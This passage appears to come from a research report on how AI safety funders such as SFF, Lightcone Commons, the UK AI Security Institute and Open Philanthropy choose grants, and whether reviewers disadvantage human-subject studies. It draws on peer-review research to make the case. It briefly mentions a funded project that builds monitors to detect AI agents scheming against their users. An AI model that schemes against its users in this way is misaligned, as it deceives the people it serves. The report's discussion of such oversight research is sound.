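Suppose the four readers of the dependence experiment are recommenders who each direct $200,000 in steps of $50,000, and the experiment needs $150,000. The first experimenter ranks it above everything else until it has $100,000, and the second until it has $150,000. In the first turn, each experimenter gives it $50,000, while the two machine learning researchers spend their money elsewhere. In the second turn, the first experimenter moves on to another project, and the second supplies the last $50,000. The experiment gets all its money without support from the machine learning researchers, who gave it 0.

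The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the system as deliberately designed to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so its grants do not represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, but it may still go ahead. Two recommenders disowned the Charter Cities Institute grant, which was still recommended at $119,000.

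*Early stage science funding* (Asparouhova, 2023) reports that many other funders of early-stage science also tend to look for one reviewer who strongly supports a project rather than a majority who approve of it.

The same feature can let through poor research. Suppose the two experimenters had scored the proposal 0 because its measure of dependence was useless, and the machine learning researchers had scored it 5 and 4 because the subject excited them. The average would again be 2.25, and a committee would rightly reject the proposal, but the S-Process could fund it in full. A system that relies on enthusiastic reviewers needs a way to make sure they understand the method.

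Some recent grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) were made on the advice of a small group of recommenders. In 2024, the Machine Learning for Socio-technical Systems Lab at the University of Rhode Island was recommended for $163,000, all from the Fairness Track. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, also entirely from that track.

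In both years, SFF also created a "synthetic mean recommender", which allocated some money according to the average of everyone's estimates. It gave nothing to either laboratory. This may be a case of a committee turning down a proposal that specialists supported, but there are other possible explanations. The estimated value of giving Wang's laboratory more money would have fallen once the Fairness Track had given it $170,000, so the synthetic recommender might have funded the laboratory if nobody else had. Recommenders on the other tracks may also have deliberately left it to their colleagues.

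Influence also depends on how much money each recommender directs. In 2025, the three people on the Fairness Track made up a quarter of the recommenders but accounted for only $1.8 million of the $34.33 million recommended, or about 5 per cent. SFF had expected the Fairness and Freedom Tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each, but the three people on the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million. The totals could mean that Tallinn deferred less to the Fairness Track or that its members saw fewer projects worth funding.

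Projects concerned with fairness received more of the money than the 5 per cent figure suggests. Applications flagged for fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.31 million. Applicants chose the labels, and recommenders on every track could support these applications.

The S-Process is now spreading to other donors through Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened its first round in 2026 with the goal of distributing about $20 million. Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of Coefficient Giving's grants), the ARM Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund all planned to take part. Each evaluator submits a ranked list of projects, and each donor can rank projects, evaluators or both. Nobody can veto another donor's grant, and when several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

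The founder of Lightcone Commons also intends to drop the requirement for an early Speculation Grant, which would remove one point at which a generalist can stop an unfamiliar proposal. Donors may bring their own evaluators, so a donor who wanted to support human studies could hire an experimental psychologist to find and rank them. The psychologist could get those studies funded without persuading any of the other evaluators, as long as the donor had enough money.

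### Expert panels

Research councils often use panels of academics, who may work in the applicant's own field. Other funders take outside advice but give their own staff a larger role. In the Alignment Project, for example, the UK AI Security Institute's research sponsors could influence a shortlisted proposal before the final decision.

The same four opinions could lead to almost any result on a panel. If a funder invited only people who run experiments, both zeros would disappear and the dependence experiment would average 4.5. A mixed panel that averaged its scores would reject the proposal, as the committee did. If the panel met to discuss the proposal, the experimenters could explain the design to the others, who might be persuaded or might find a real problem.

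| Procedure | Likely result for scores of 5, 4, 0 and 0 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Programme officer | Depends on which reader is the officer | Good outside advice |
| Average with a threshold of 2.5 | Rejected at 2.25 | Unfamiliar reviewers abstain |
| S-Process | Funded, if it ranks high on the supporters' lists | Supporters direct too little money or prefer other projects |
| Expert panel | Depends on who sits on it and how they reach a decision | Discussion, or different members |

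Schmidt Sciences' AI at Work programme shows which projects get funded when almost everyone involved is an economist. It supports research on how AI affects jobs, wages and productivity, and asked economists to find, review and select the projects. According to Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026), the panel included David Autor, Ioana Marinescu, John List, and the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Two research organisations, J-PAL and UNU-WIDER, also took part. They chose 19 projects from more than 300 applicants, and the winners planned randomised trials and similar field studies in workplaces.

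A panel like this is unlikely to reject a proposal just because it involves people. Economists are familiar with field experiments, and List is known for them. But the programme cannot show whether economists favour their own discipline or whether technical reviewers are biased against it. Schmidt Sciences was looking for labour economists, so technical safety researchers did not compete with them for the same money. All 19 winners study economic questions, but that was settled before the panel met. The success rate of about 6 per cent cannot show bias either, because it depends on the budget and the number of applicants as well as the reviewers' preferences.

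To detect a bias, Schmidt Sciences would have to give the same mixed set of applications to economists and to machine learning researchers and compare the two groups' scores, because a list of winners from a single panel is not enough to reveal one. Researchers have run experiments on reviewers in other sciences.

### The disciplines of those who choose

Several funders name at least some of their decision-makers. For 2025, SFF named nine of its twelve recommenders, and the other three chose to remain anonymous. The named recommenders on the Fairness Track were Irene Solaiman and the literature reviewers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár. Those on the Main Track included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from very advanced AI.

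Lightcone Commons has also published a list of evaluators for its first round, including Soares, the early alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Yafah Edelman of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Caleb Parikh, who runs the ARM Fund. The platform describes the evaluators by their jobs and writing, not their academic training, and none of the descriptions mentions psychology, sociology or experiments on people. This suggests a shortage of specialists in human studies, but the descriptions may leave out a relevant degree or a good knowledge of statistics.

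SFF's recommenders also change between rounds, so one year's list is a poor guide to the next. A rejected applicant who reapplies may have reviewers with different expertise.

The closest thing to a count across several funders is an estimate in an Effective Altruism Forum post that AI safety grant-making teams had four academic-style researchers for every political advocate. The post's author thought this made the teams too ready to fund research on AI governance, when the field needed more people to campaign for policies. He had built up an advocacy organisation and criticised how funders had judged it, so he had a personal stake in the argument.

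His count compares researchers with advocates, so it doesn't distinguish technical disciplines from social ones. A team could replace every machine learning researcher with a sociologist without changing the four-to-one ratio. The count gives some reason to ask whether grantmakers favour work that resembles their own, but no reason to conclude that they reject human studies.

SFF's organisers promised to choose recommenders with relevant backgrounds for its 2026 rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. They could do the same for research on how people use AI, where expertise in the method may matter as much as knowledge of the subject.

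### Advice after the selection

Social scientists can also influence technical projects without choosing which ones get money. Stanford University began the Ethics and Society Review to do this for grants from a large AI institute on its campus. The review starts only after the institute has assessed proposals on merit and decided which ones it would like to fund (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues 2021, *ESR*).

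Applicants submit a statement about possible harm to society and their plans for reducing it. At least two members of a faculty panel read each statement, one from the proposal's broad field and one with a different perspective. The first-year panel drew on anthropology, communication, history, philosophy, political science and sociology, as well as computer science, engineering and medicine. Members rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. If members are worried, the researchers must respond before the institute releases the money. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

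One team wanted to build AI tutors and test them in schools. The panel asked whether the tutors might replace teachers, which students would appear in the data, and whether a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. In response, the team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, testing them with diverse groups of students, and consulting experts on educational equity.

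In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and eventually supported all of them. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 small ones. Of the researchers who answered a survey about the small grants, 58 per cent felt the process had influenced their project's design. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that some had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review, so the process might have less effect on researchers elsewhere.

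Such a panel can add sociotechnical questions to a technical project, and may lead the team to recruit a social scientist. But it never sees a sociologist's own proposal if the merit reviewers have already rejected it. A funder that wanted more human studies in its portfolio would have to bring the panel's expertise into merit review.

### What funders do not publish

These funders do not release complete sets of rejected applications, individual scores and reviewers' fields, all of which researchers would need to find out whether reviewers mark down unfamiliar methods. The Long-Term Future Fund published descriptions of most of the grants it made. *December 2021 grant recommendations*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, also reports that the fund accepted 54 per cent of applications, excluding those it turned down at the first sift. Nobody can calculate a separate rate for human studies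 without knowing which methods the rejected proposals used.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) discloses more about its decisions. It publishes how much each track recommended for each successful organisation, and lets recommenders share their own estimates if they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists recommendations that went beyond Tallinn's budget, so that other donors can fund them. But these lists do not include applications that no speculator supported.

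Descriptions of other programmes can be much vaguer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* attributes one set of awards to "a rigorous review process". A psychologist whose proposal was rejected could not tell from that phrase whether any of her reviewers had run an experiment on people.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Applicants may not want rivals to see their ideas or employers to learn that they are looking for money, and reviewers may be less frank if their comments will be public. Openness can also distort reviews. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, carries a discussion of a $1 million round on grantmaking.ai with a public review process. One commenter warned that reviewers might follow the first few comments or favour recognisable names, and suggested collecting their initial opinions in private.

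Funders could protect applicants by publishing totals instead of proposals. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports with breakdowns by cause area and grant size. It could add how many applications involved collecting new data from people, how many of those it funded, and how often a reviewer had experience with the proposed method. It would also help to know whether the reviewers behind the two scores of 0 in the imaginary committee thought the experiment was worthless or did not know how to judge it.

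## What studies of peer review show about unfamiliar disciplines

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of grant review at AI safety funders. The best evidence on how reviewers treat unfamiliar research comes from other sciences, mainly medicine, where public funders receive thousands of applications a year and have sometimes let researchers analyse the rejected ones. The imaginary committee turned down the dependence experiment because two machine learning researchers scored it 0. Studies of real reviewers give mixed evidence on how likely that is.

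### Proposals that combine disciplines

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, which covers every discipline, over five years. Applicants chose from a list of 1,238 research fields and stated what percentage of their project belonged to each field they chose.

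Bromham and colleagues turned these percentages into a score from 0 to 1, using a measure that ecologists developed for biodiversity. A project scores higher if it divides its work evenly between fields and if those fields are far apart. An equal mix of psychology and computing would score higher than a mix of two branches of psychology, or than a computing project with 5 per cent psychology. They then fitted this line:

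log-odds of success = −1.355 − 0.403 × score

The study puts the chance of success at 20.5 per cent for a single-field proposal and 14.7 per cent for the most interdisciplinary proposal, a little over a quarter lower. The pattern held after adjustment for the year, main field, number of investigators and type of institution, and it appeared in nearly every field. Most mixed proposals based in less successful fields did not gain from including other fields, although they should have if mixed proposals merely averaged the success rates of their component fields.

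Bromham and colleagues could not measure how good the proposals were, which is the study's main weakness. Reviewers may have lacked the knowledge to judge every part of a mixed project. But the average quality of such projects may also differ, because they can be less focused and their teams need time to develop a shared language. The score also doesn't account for who reviews the project. A psychologist's experiment on chatbot users might score close to 0 because it is ordinary psychology, yet be unfamiliar to everyone on a safety fund's committee.

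Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021) reached a more encouraging result in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, which analysed 44,419 grants from Britain's seven research councils. They compared lead researchers funded by at least two councils with those funded by only one. They matched 709 pairs on their institutions, earlier grants and publications up to 2010, and followed their funding until 2018. The researchers funded by at least two councils won 0.23 more grants on average (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 0.43), and their grants were slightly larger. In a similar comparison of 958 pairs, however, their papers received fewer citations.

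Both findings can be true because Bromham and colleagues measured the chance that a proposal succeeds, while Sun and colleagues counted what a person wins over several years. At the Australian rates, a specialist who submits ten proposals can expect about two grants. A researcher whose proposals are all highly interdisciplinary would need to submit 14 to win as many. Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals, so they could not tell whether their interdisciplinary researchers applied more often. They think it more likely that these researchers gradually got better at attracting money.

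The two studies also define interdisciplinary work differently. Sun and colleagues would count someone with a physics grant from one council and a biology grant from another as interdisciplinary, even if neither proposal combined disciplines. Their interdisciplinary group therefore includes only people who have won at least two grants, and leaves out those who gave up after early rejections. The Australian result is probably more relevant to a psychologist applying to a safety funder for the first time.

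Reviewers might resist a field for reasons besides ignorance of it. Fini reports in *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move* that colleagues penalise interdisciplinary scientists more heavily the better they perform, because they see these scientists as a threat to the status quo. This research was about scientists' careers, so it is only indirect evidence about grant proposals.

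### Close and distant reviewers

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment at an American medical school to test how reviewers' expertise affects their scores. They collected 150 short proposals for research on hormonal diseases and recruited 142 medical researchers to review them, some of whom had never published on the subject. Each reviewer scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, working alone and without knowing who had written them. Because of the random assignment, a difference between specialists' and outsiders' scores could not be due to specialists receiving worse proposals.

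A librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured how much these overlapped with the keywords of each reviewer's publications. Reviewers with less overlap gave higher scores. Scores from reviewers with the least overlap were 0.86 points higher than scores from those with the most, after adjusting for differences between proposals and for how generous each reviewer was. This gap is about half a standard deviation of the remaining variation. Boudreau and colleagues think people who know a subject well notice more problems with a proposal.

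This is the reverse of what happened to the dependence experiment. If real reviewers behaved like those at the medical school, the two experimenters might have complained about how the study measured dependence, and the machine learning researchers might have scored it generously.

But all 142 reviewers were medical researchers, and Boudreau and colleagues compare the distances between their fields to those between subfields of a science. A heart specialist reading about diabetes can still recognise a sound clinical trial, whereas a machine learning researcher may not know what a sound interview study looks like. The proposals also all concerned the same group of diseases, so no reviewer had to decide whether a whole type of research belonged in the programme.

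Boudreau and colleagues found a larger penalty for novelty, which they measured by how many of a proposal's pairs of keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty helped. This part of the study was not a true experiment, because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals, so the most novel ideas may also have been less promising. It also used only the 689 scores for proposals from within the university.

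A human study can be unfamiliar to a safety funder without being novel in this sense. For example, psychologists have used attachment questionnaires for decades. A project that trains a model not to claim to feel affection and then measures users' attachment to it would be a newer combination, and more likely to incur the penalty.

### Expertise and bias

Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, favoured work close to their own. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the draft of an article published in 2017, Li (2013) linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that assessed them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

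Good researchers receive more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who served four-year terms and had more influence than temporary ones. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that applicants cited by two reviewers were of similar measured quality whether those reviewers were permanent, temporary or one of each. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as if the application's quality had been a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

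This advantage could come from expertise or from bias. A reviewer who knows a field may recognise a strong proposal that others would miss, or she may want money for her own subject. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to know what happened to weak proposals as well as strong ones, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| Reviewers | Strong proposals funded | Weak proposals funded |
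|---|---|---|
| Distant from the subject | 30% | 20% |
| Close, with better information only | 35% | 15% |
| Close, with a bias towards their field only | 35% | 25% |
| Close, with both | 40% | 20% |

Better information and bias each raise the success rate of strong proposals to 35 per cent, so anyone who looked only at those proposals could not tell the two apart. Better information widens the gap between strong and weak proposals, while bias raises the success rates of both.

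Li could look for this pattern because NIH applicants often had nearly finished the research before they applied, and published it whether or not they won the grant. She matched applications with papers the same people published soon afterwards, and used citations to measure quality. She found that close reviewers were better informed but also biased in favour of their own area. In the draft, she estimated that treating applicants close to permanent members as if they were unrelated would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3 per cent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3 per cent. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

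Citations are a questionable measure of reviewers' judgement. If a large field mostly cites itself, its research will look better than equally good research elsewhere, and some of the reviewers' bias will look like good judgement. The problem would be worse in AI safety, where an interview study in hospitals might change how doctors use chatbots and still receive few citations from machine learning researchers.

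Differences in procedure may explain why Li found that reviewers favoured work close to their own, while Boudreau and colleagues found that they judged it more harshly. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee, while those at the medical school worked alone on anonymous proposals. A reviewer may be strict about ideas in her own field but generous to people whose research she already uses.

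The two studies agree that close reviewers seem better at telling good proposals apart. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals by their closest reviewers' scores alone, the average proposal moved by almost 32 places. Further analysis suggested that these reviewers were especially good at distinguishing between the best proposals. A safety funder should therefore ask a psychologist to read the dependence experiment, even if she is its harshest critic.

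### Success rates by topic

NIH data also show that some topics win funding less often than others. This finding came from research into a racial gap in funding. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* describes an analysis by Ginther and colleagues of applications from 2000 to 2006. NIH funded 17.1 per cent of those led by Black researchers and 29.3 per cent of those led by white researchers. In 2019, Hoppe and colleagues attributed over 20 per cent of the gap to applicants' choice of topic. *Steps towards equity in research* explains that Black applicants more often chose subjects such as community and population health, which had lower award rates than research at earlier, more laboratory-based stages. *Intersectional inequalities in science* lists research on human subjects among the less successful topics.

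*Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, a reanalysis that shares an author with the original study, suggests that the original results stem from differences in award rates across NIH, rather than from reviewers preferring research on laboratory mechanisms to research on people. NIH has 24 institutes and centres that award grants, each with its own budget and priorities, and some fund a much larger share of their applications than others.

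The reanalysis found that the topics Black applicants favoured had received similar peer review results to others, and that their lower funding was mainly due to the institutes' award rates. Award rates can produce such a gap even when reviewers score two subjects equally well. Suppose that one institute funds 25 per cent of its applications and another funds 10 per cent. If 80 per cent of community health applications go to the second institute and the rest to the first, 13 per cent of them will succeed. If 80 per cent of laboratory research applications go to the first and the rest to the second, 22 per cent will succeed.

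Something similar could happen in AI safety if proposals for human studies mostly go to small programmes. The UK AI Security Institute set aside much less for its systemic grants than for the Alignment Project, so psychologists who applied for systemic grants could have had a low success rate even if every reviewer admired their work. Training reviewers would do little to help in that case, because the low success rate would result from the size of the budget.

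Expected success rates can also change what people propose. *Strengthening and Sustaining Inter-Institutional Research Collaborations and Partnerships* advises research centres to encourage junior researchers who work on health disparities to add studies of biological mechanisms, which would make them more competitive. If the researchers do this, reviewers will see fewer proposals purely about communities, and the record of proposals will understate how much of that research people wanted to do. One student Bo and colleagues interviewed was making a similar compromise by planning a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research.

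### Disagreement and deference

Reviewers often disagree even when they come from the same field. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agreement between reviewers was barely better than chance. In their own experiment, differences between proposals explained only 26 per cent of the variation in scores, and some of that would have arisen by chance. Differences in how strict reviewers were explained another 19 per cent.

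Averaging more scores reduces this kind of noise. If a share *r* of the variation in single scores reflects real differences between proposals, the equivalent share for the average of *k* independent reviewers is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If *r* is 0.2, roughly the value for the medical school's reviewers, the average of four scores has a reliability of only 0.5, so half of the variation between proposals' averages is noise. Fourteen reviewers, about the number who read each proposal in the experiment, would raise the reliability to 0.78, but few funders can assign that many to each proposal. Extra reviewers also would not help if they all misunderstood interviews in the same way.

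For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of American panels that award grants and fellowships in the social sciences and humanities. She found that when panels met, members generally deferred to whoever knew the applicant's field best. This custom would prevent two machine learning researchers from rejecting a psychology proposal they did not understand. It would also leave the decision to one or two people, and single opinions are unreliable. If the only psychologist on a panel disliked the dependence experiment, her colleagues might reject it on her word. Lamont's panellists also had more in common with one another than a psychologist has with a machine learning researcher, who might not accept that interviews require expertise and so might not defer.

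### Remedies that funders have tried or considered

Adding a suitable expert to the panel is the simplest remedy, and evidence from Li and from Boudreau and colleagues gives it some support. The funder may then have to correct for the expert's severity. Boudreau and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for each reviewer's usual generosity and distance from the subject. For example, if a psychologist's scores average 1 and a colleague's average 2.5, a score of 3 is much higher praise from the psychologist. But the correction works properly only if both reviewers read a similar mixture of proposals. If the psychologist reads only human studies, the funder cannot tell whether she is strict or the studies are weak.

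A separate scheme for interdisciplinary research can recruit reviewers to suit the projects. Bromham and colleagues propose using their score to identify applications that need reviewers with experience in several fields. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, argues that different kinds of interdisciplinary work may need different review processes, because specialists may not know how to judge a plan for combining disciplines. A project in which a psychologist checks the questions in a benchmark needs little more than review by another psychologist. A project that trains a new model and tests its effects on users also needs a reviewer who can judge whether the training could produce a change large enough for the experiment to detect.

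A separate scheme also protects some money from competition with technical projects. But as the reanalysis of NIH funding showed, applicants to a small scheme can do worse than they would have done elsewhere, even if its reviewers understand their work well.

The US National Science Foundation has considered "golden tickets", which let one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the others do not support. Either of the two experimenters could have used one to fund the dependence experiment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure has a similar effect. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) favours giving money to the proposals that came closest to winning. This might also have helped the dependence experiment, which averaged 2.25 against a threshold of 2.5. The choice between the two methods matters more for a proposal that one reviewer loves and everyone else scores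 badly, because only a golden ticket could get it funded.

In a partial lottery, reviewers exclude the weak proposals, sometimes fund the best ones directly, and draw lots among the rest. The American Economic Association mentions the arguments that this could save researchers much of the time they spend on applications and would stop insiders' prejudices from affecting the draw. A lottery can help an unfamiliar proposal, but only if reviewers judge it good enough to enter. Suppose the imaginary committee has enough money for four more grants and draws lots among the 12 proposals with averages between 2 and 3. The dependence experiment would then have a one-in-three chance instead of none. But if the machine learning researchers had each scored it −1 instead of 0, its average would have been 1.75 and it would not have entered the draw.

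*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* reports an NIH test of another remedy, hiding applicants' identities from reviewers. This is a sensible way to look for racial bias or deference to famous names, but it would do little for a psychologist who is at a disadvantage because of her method, since reviewers would still see that she plans to interview people.

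For now, a funder would be unwise to rely on language models for expertise its reviewers lack. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated reviewers noticed flaws inserted into six proposals to Britain's research council for engineering and physical sciences. A "council" of simulated experts did no better than a single pass by one model, although it needed much more computation. Reviewing each section separately worked best, but every system missed most of the problems with clarity. Six proposals are too few to settle the matter, and the study does not show how a simulated psychologist would compare with a real one.

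### Applying these findings to AI safety funders

Reviewers of AI safety applications almost certainly disagree with one another too. Funders in the field often use fewer reviewers than a public research council does, and a programme officer may be the only person who studies an application in detail. A few decisions, such as one psychologist's rejection or several grants for human studies, are therefore weak evidence of how a funder views a discipline or how fair its review is.

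Close expertise is probably valuable in AI safety funding too, but small teams will find it harder to obtain. An NIH committee might have 30 or more members, so at least one of them usually knows the subject. The custom of deference that Lamont describes is little help to a programme officer who works alone, because she has no psychologist to defer to.

It is much less certain whether reviewers unfamiliar with a discipline would be too harsh or too generous. Li's results suggest that machine learning researchers would favour their own field, while Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that they would be more lenient towards other fields. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers value human methods less than sociotechnical researchers do, which makes harshness somewhat more likely, but their respondents rated methods in general and did not score any proposals.

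The Australian figures do not apply directly to AI safety funders, mainly because these funders have narrower missions than the Discovery Programme, which supports fundamental research in all fields. A philanthropy concerned with human extinction might reject an excellent study of lonely chatbot users because it is off topic. A low success rate for such studies could reflect the funder's priorities, or it could mean that reviewers underestimated how well the studies would work. Funders could distinguish these cases by asking reviewers to score relevance and quality separately.

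Most safety funders also receive too few applications to detect a penalty as large as the Australian one from their records. Distinguishing a 20.5 per cent success rate from a 14.7 per cent one, with the usual 80 per cent power, takes about 670 applications in each group. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 150 a year in 2020. Even if half of them had been human studies, the fund would have needed about nine years of data.

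An experiment would be much quicker. Researchers could follow Thorne and colleagues' method and prepare two versions of each proposal, identical except that one would use a benchmark and the other a human study. Every reviewer would score some proposals of each kind, but never both versions of the same one. If reviewers' average scores for the two kinds had a correlation of 0.5, about 31 reviewers would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Several funders would probably have to take part, because few have that many reviewers.

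## Which projects were funded, and whether the mix is changing

One sociotechnical researcher who helps review grant applications has seen promising movement towards including sociotechnical work in funding for AI safety and ethics. Bo and colleagues, who interviewed this researcher, paraphrase the remark in a single clause and do not specify a funder, period or amount. The movement could mean more applications, friendlier discussions among reviewers or more awards, and only the awards would appear in a list of grants.

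The reviewer also told Bo and colleagues that AI safety was still too young a field to treat research on people as essential to evaluation, which makes the good news about funding a little more credible. Among the other interviewees, two sociotechnical researchers had enough support from their laboratories, while a governance researcher felt that the conference where Bo and colleagues did most of their recruiting still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

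### Promises, awards and payments

Funders' totals can refer to money announced, awarded or paid, and these are easily confused. For example, the Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the UK government also advertised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at the time. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the first grants in February 2026, put the funding "available" at £27 million. By August 2026, AISI was describing over £27 million as already awarded. AISI normally pays in arrears, so researchers had probably received much less.

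Announced grants may also go unpaid. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, includes about $32 million in safety grants that the FTX Future Fund made between February and August 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt that November, so some grantees may never have received their money.

It is also hard to decide which grants to count as human studies, because neither the applicant's department nor the project's subject is a reliable guide. The Alignment Project funded the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to work out how rules, incentives and control over an AI system's memory affect its behaviour. Economics is a social science, but AISI describes no plan to collect data from anyone. King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025) describes a £300,000 grant from Open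 Philanthropy for detecting whether language models are biased, deceptive or harmful. Bias is a classic sociotechnical subject, but the researchers, from informatics and engineering, plan to develop statistical methods for checking models.

A more useful test is whether a project will collect new data from people. Even this test does not work for general support, meaning grants that an organisation can spend as it likes. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants included $6.9 million of general support for Epoch AI and $4 million for the Center for AI Safety, together almost a quarter of its safety spending that year. The grant records do not show how much of this money, if any, paid for research on people.

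### The safety philanthropies

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts spending on AI safety in 2023 at about $46 million for Open Philanthropy, $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. It covers research on risks from advanced AI, especially existential ones, and deliberately leaves out work on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. Many sociotechnical projects therefore fall outside these figures, which might not change even if philanthropies doubled their spending on such projects.

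The broader totals in the same overview are uncertain. It estimates that AI companies spend $32 million a year on safety research, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That estimate comes mostly from guessing the size of their safety teams and multiplying by salaries. For universities, the range is $220,000 to $64 million, depending on how much related academic work counts. A sociotechnical share calculated from these totals would be close to meaningless.

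The median safety grant was about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. A grant of median size from either of the first two would cover the hypothetical $43,200 online experiment, but one from the Long-Term Future Fund would not. None of the three would cover the experiment with 100 specialists.

Two outside counts of Open Philanthropy's technical grants for 2024 differ considerably. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight. (Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder is Open Philanthropy.) The other count was $28 million for technical safety research, 68 per cent of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding those leaves about $9 million, so much of the difference may come from what each count included.

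Uplift studies are also evaluations, so the 68 per cent does not measure computational research. Still, the figure suggests that Open Philanthropy was putting most of its technical money into measuring models, and a change in the methods it funds would have to show up inside that category. The $40 million it expected to spend through its 2025 call cannot show whether the methods changed, because it was a forecast without a list of projects.

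Industry's pooled fund had similar priorities. The Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total from its AI Safety Fund, for biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. Apollo Research is using its grant to build monitors that detect agents scheming against their users, and the California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect disguised biological threats. Both projects are technical. Research on synthetic content could easily involve people, for instance by testing whether they recognise a faked video, but the topic alone does not show whether the funded projects do so.

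### Britain's systemic safety grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Systemic AI Safety Grants are a better test, because AISI set them up to study AI's effects on society and published every project's title. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 awards of up to £200,000, chosen from more than 300 applications. The table sorts the funded projects by whether their titles and AISI's short summaries suggest that researchers will collect data from people.

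| New data from people? | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 3 | Effects of automation on operators' skills; AI risk training for union members; risks of AI in local government |
| Possible | 9 | Disinformation during security incidents; language models in clinics; AI in judicial decisions; smart wearables |
| No sign | 8 | AI agents in competitive games; confidential computing; synthetic data for self-driving vehicles |

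On this coding, human studies make up between 15 and 60 per cent of the awards. The range is wide because most project titles give the subject but not the method. The Alan Turing Institute's project on disinformation and public disorder, for example, could use interviews with police officers, a collection of social media posts, or both. Another reader might put several projects in different rows. Even the lower figure is far above the 1.1 per cent that Silva and Oduro found in published safety papers, although they counted completed studies at certain conferences, while the awards are for planned work.

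The eight projects with no sign of human data are surprising, because the programme had ruled out work on models themselves. Four of the 20 winners are studying the safety or behaviour of AI agents on computers, in games, in telecom networks or in groups. A team at Oxford is using a philosophical account of hard choices to make AI systems' decisions better and "safer and more aligned", a project that would also have suited the Alignment Project. Counting the whole systemic programme as sociotechnical spending would therefore overstate the amount, perhaps by a third or more.

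Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the programme would begin with £4 million and grow to £8.5 million. Twenty awards at the maximum size would use exactly £4 million. The remaining £4.5 million could have paid for the larger grants that AISI had planned to offer next.

The programme's 20 projects went ahead after the UK AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In mid-2025, a page on the institute's website listed the application window as closed and the projects as in progress. The page gave no date for the larger grants, though the institute was advertising the security-focused Challenge Fund. This looks like a move away from systemic research, but the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of a decision, and the institute could have continued some of the work through its own staff.

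### The Alignment Project's first 60 grants

The Alignment Project is much larger. If the £27 million went entirely to the first 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, more than twice the maximum grant for a systemic project. The money also came from a wider group of funders. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and other backers included Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian governments' safety institutes.

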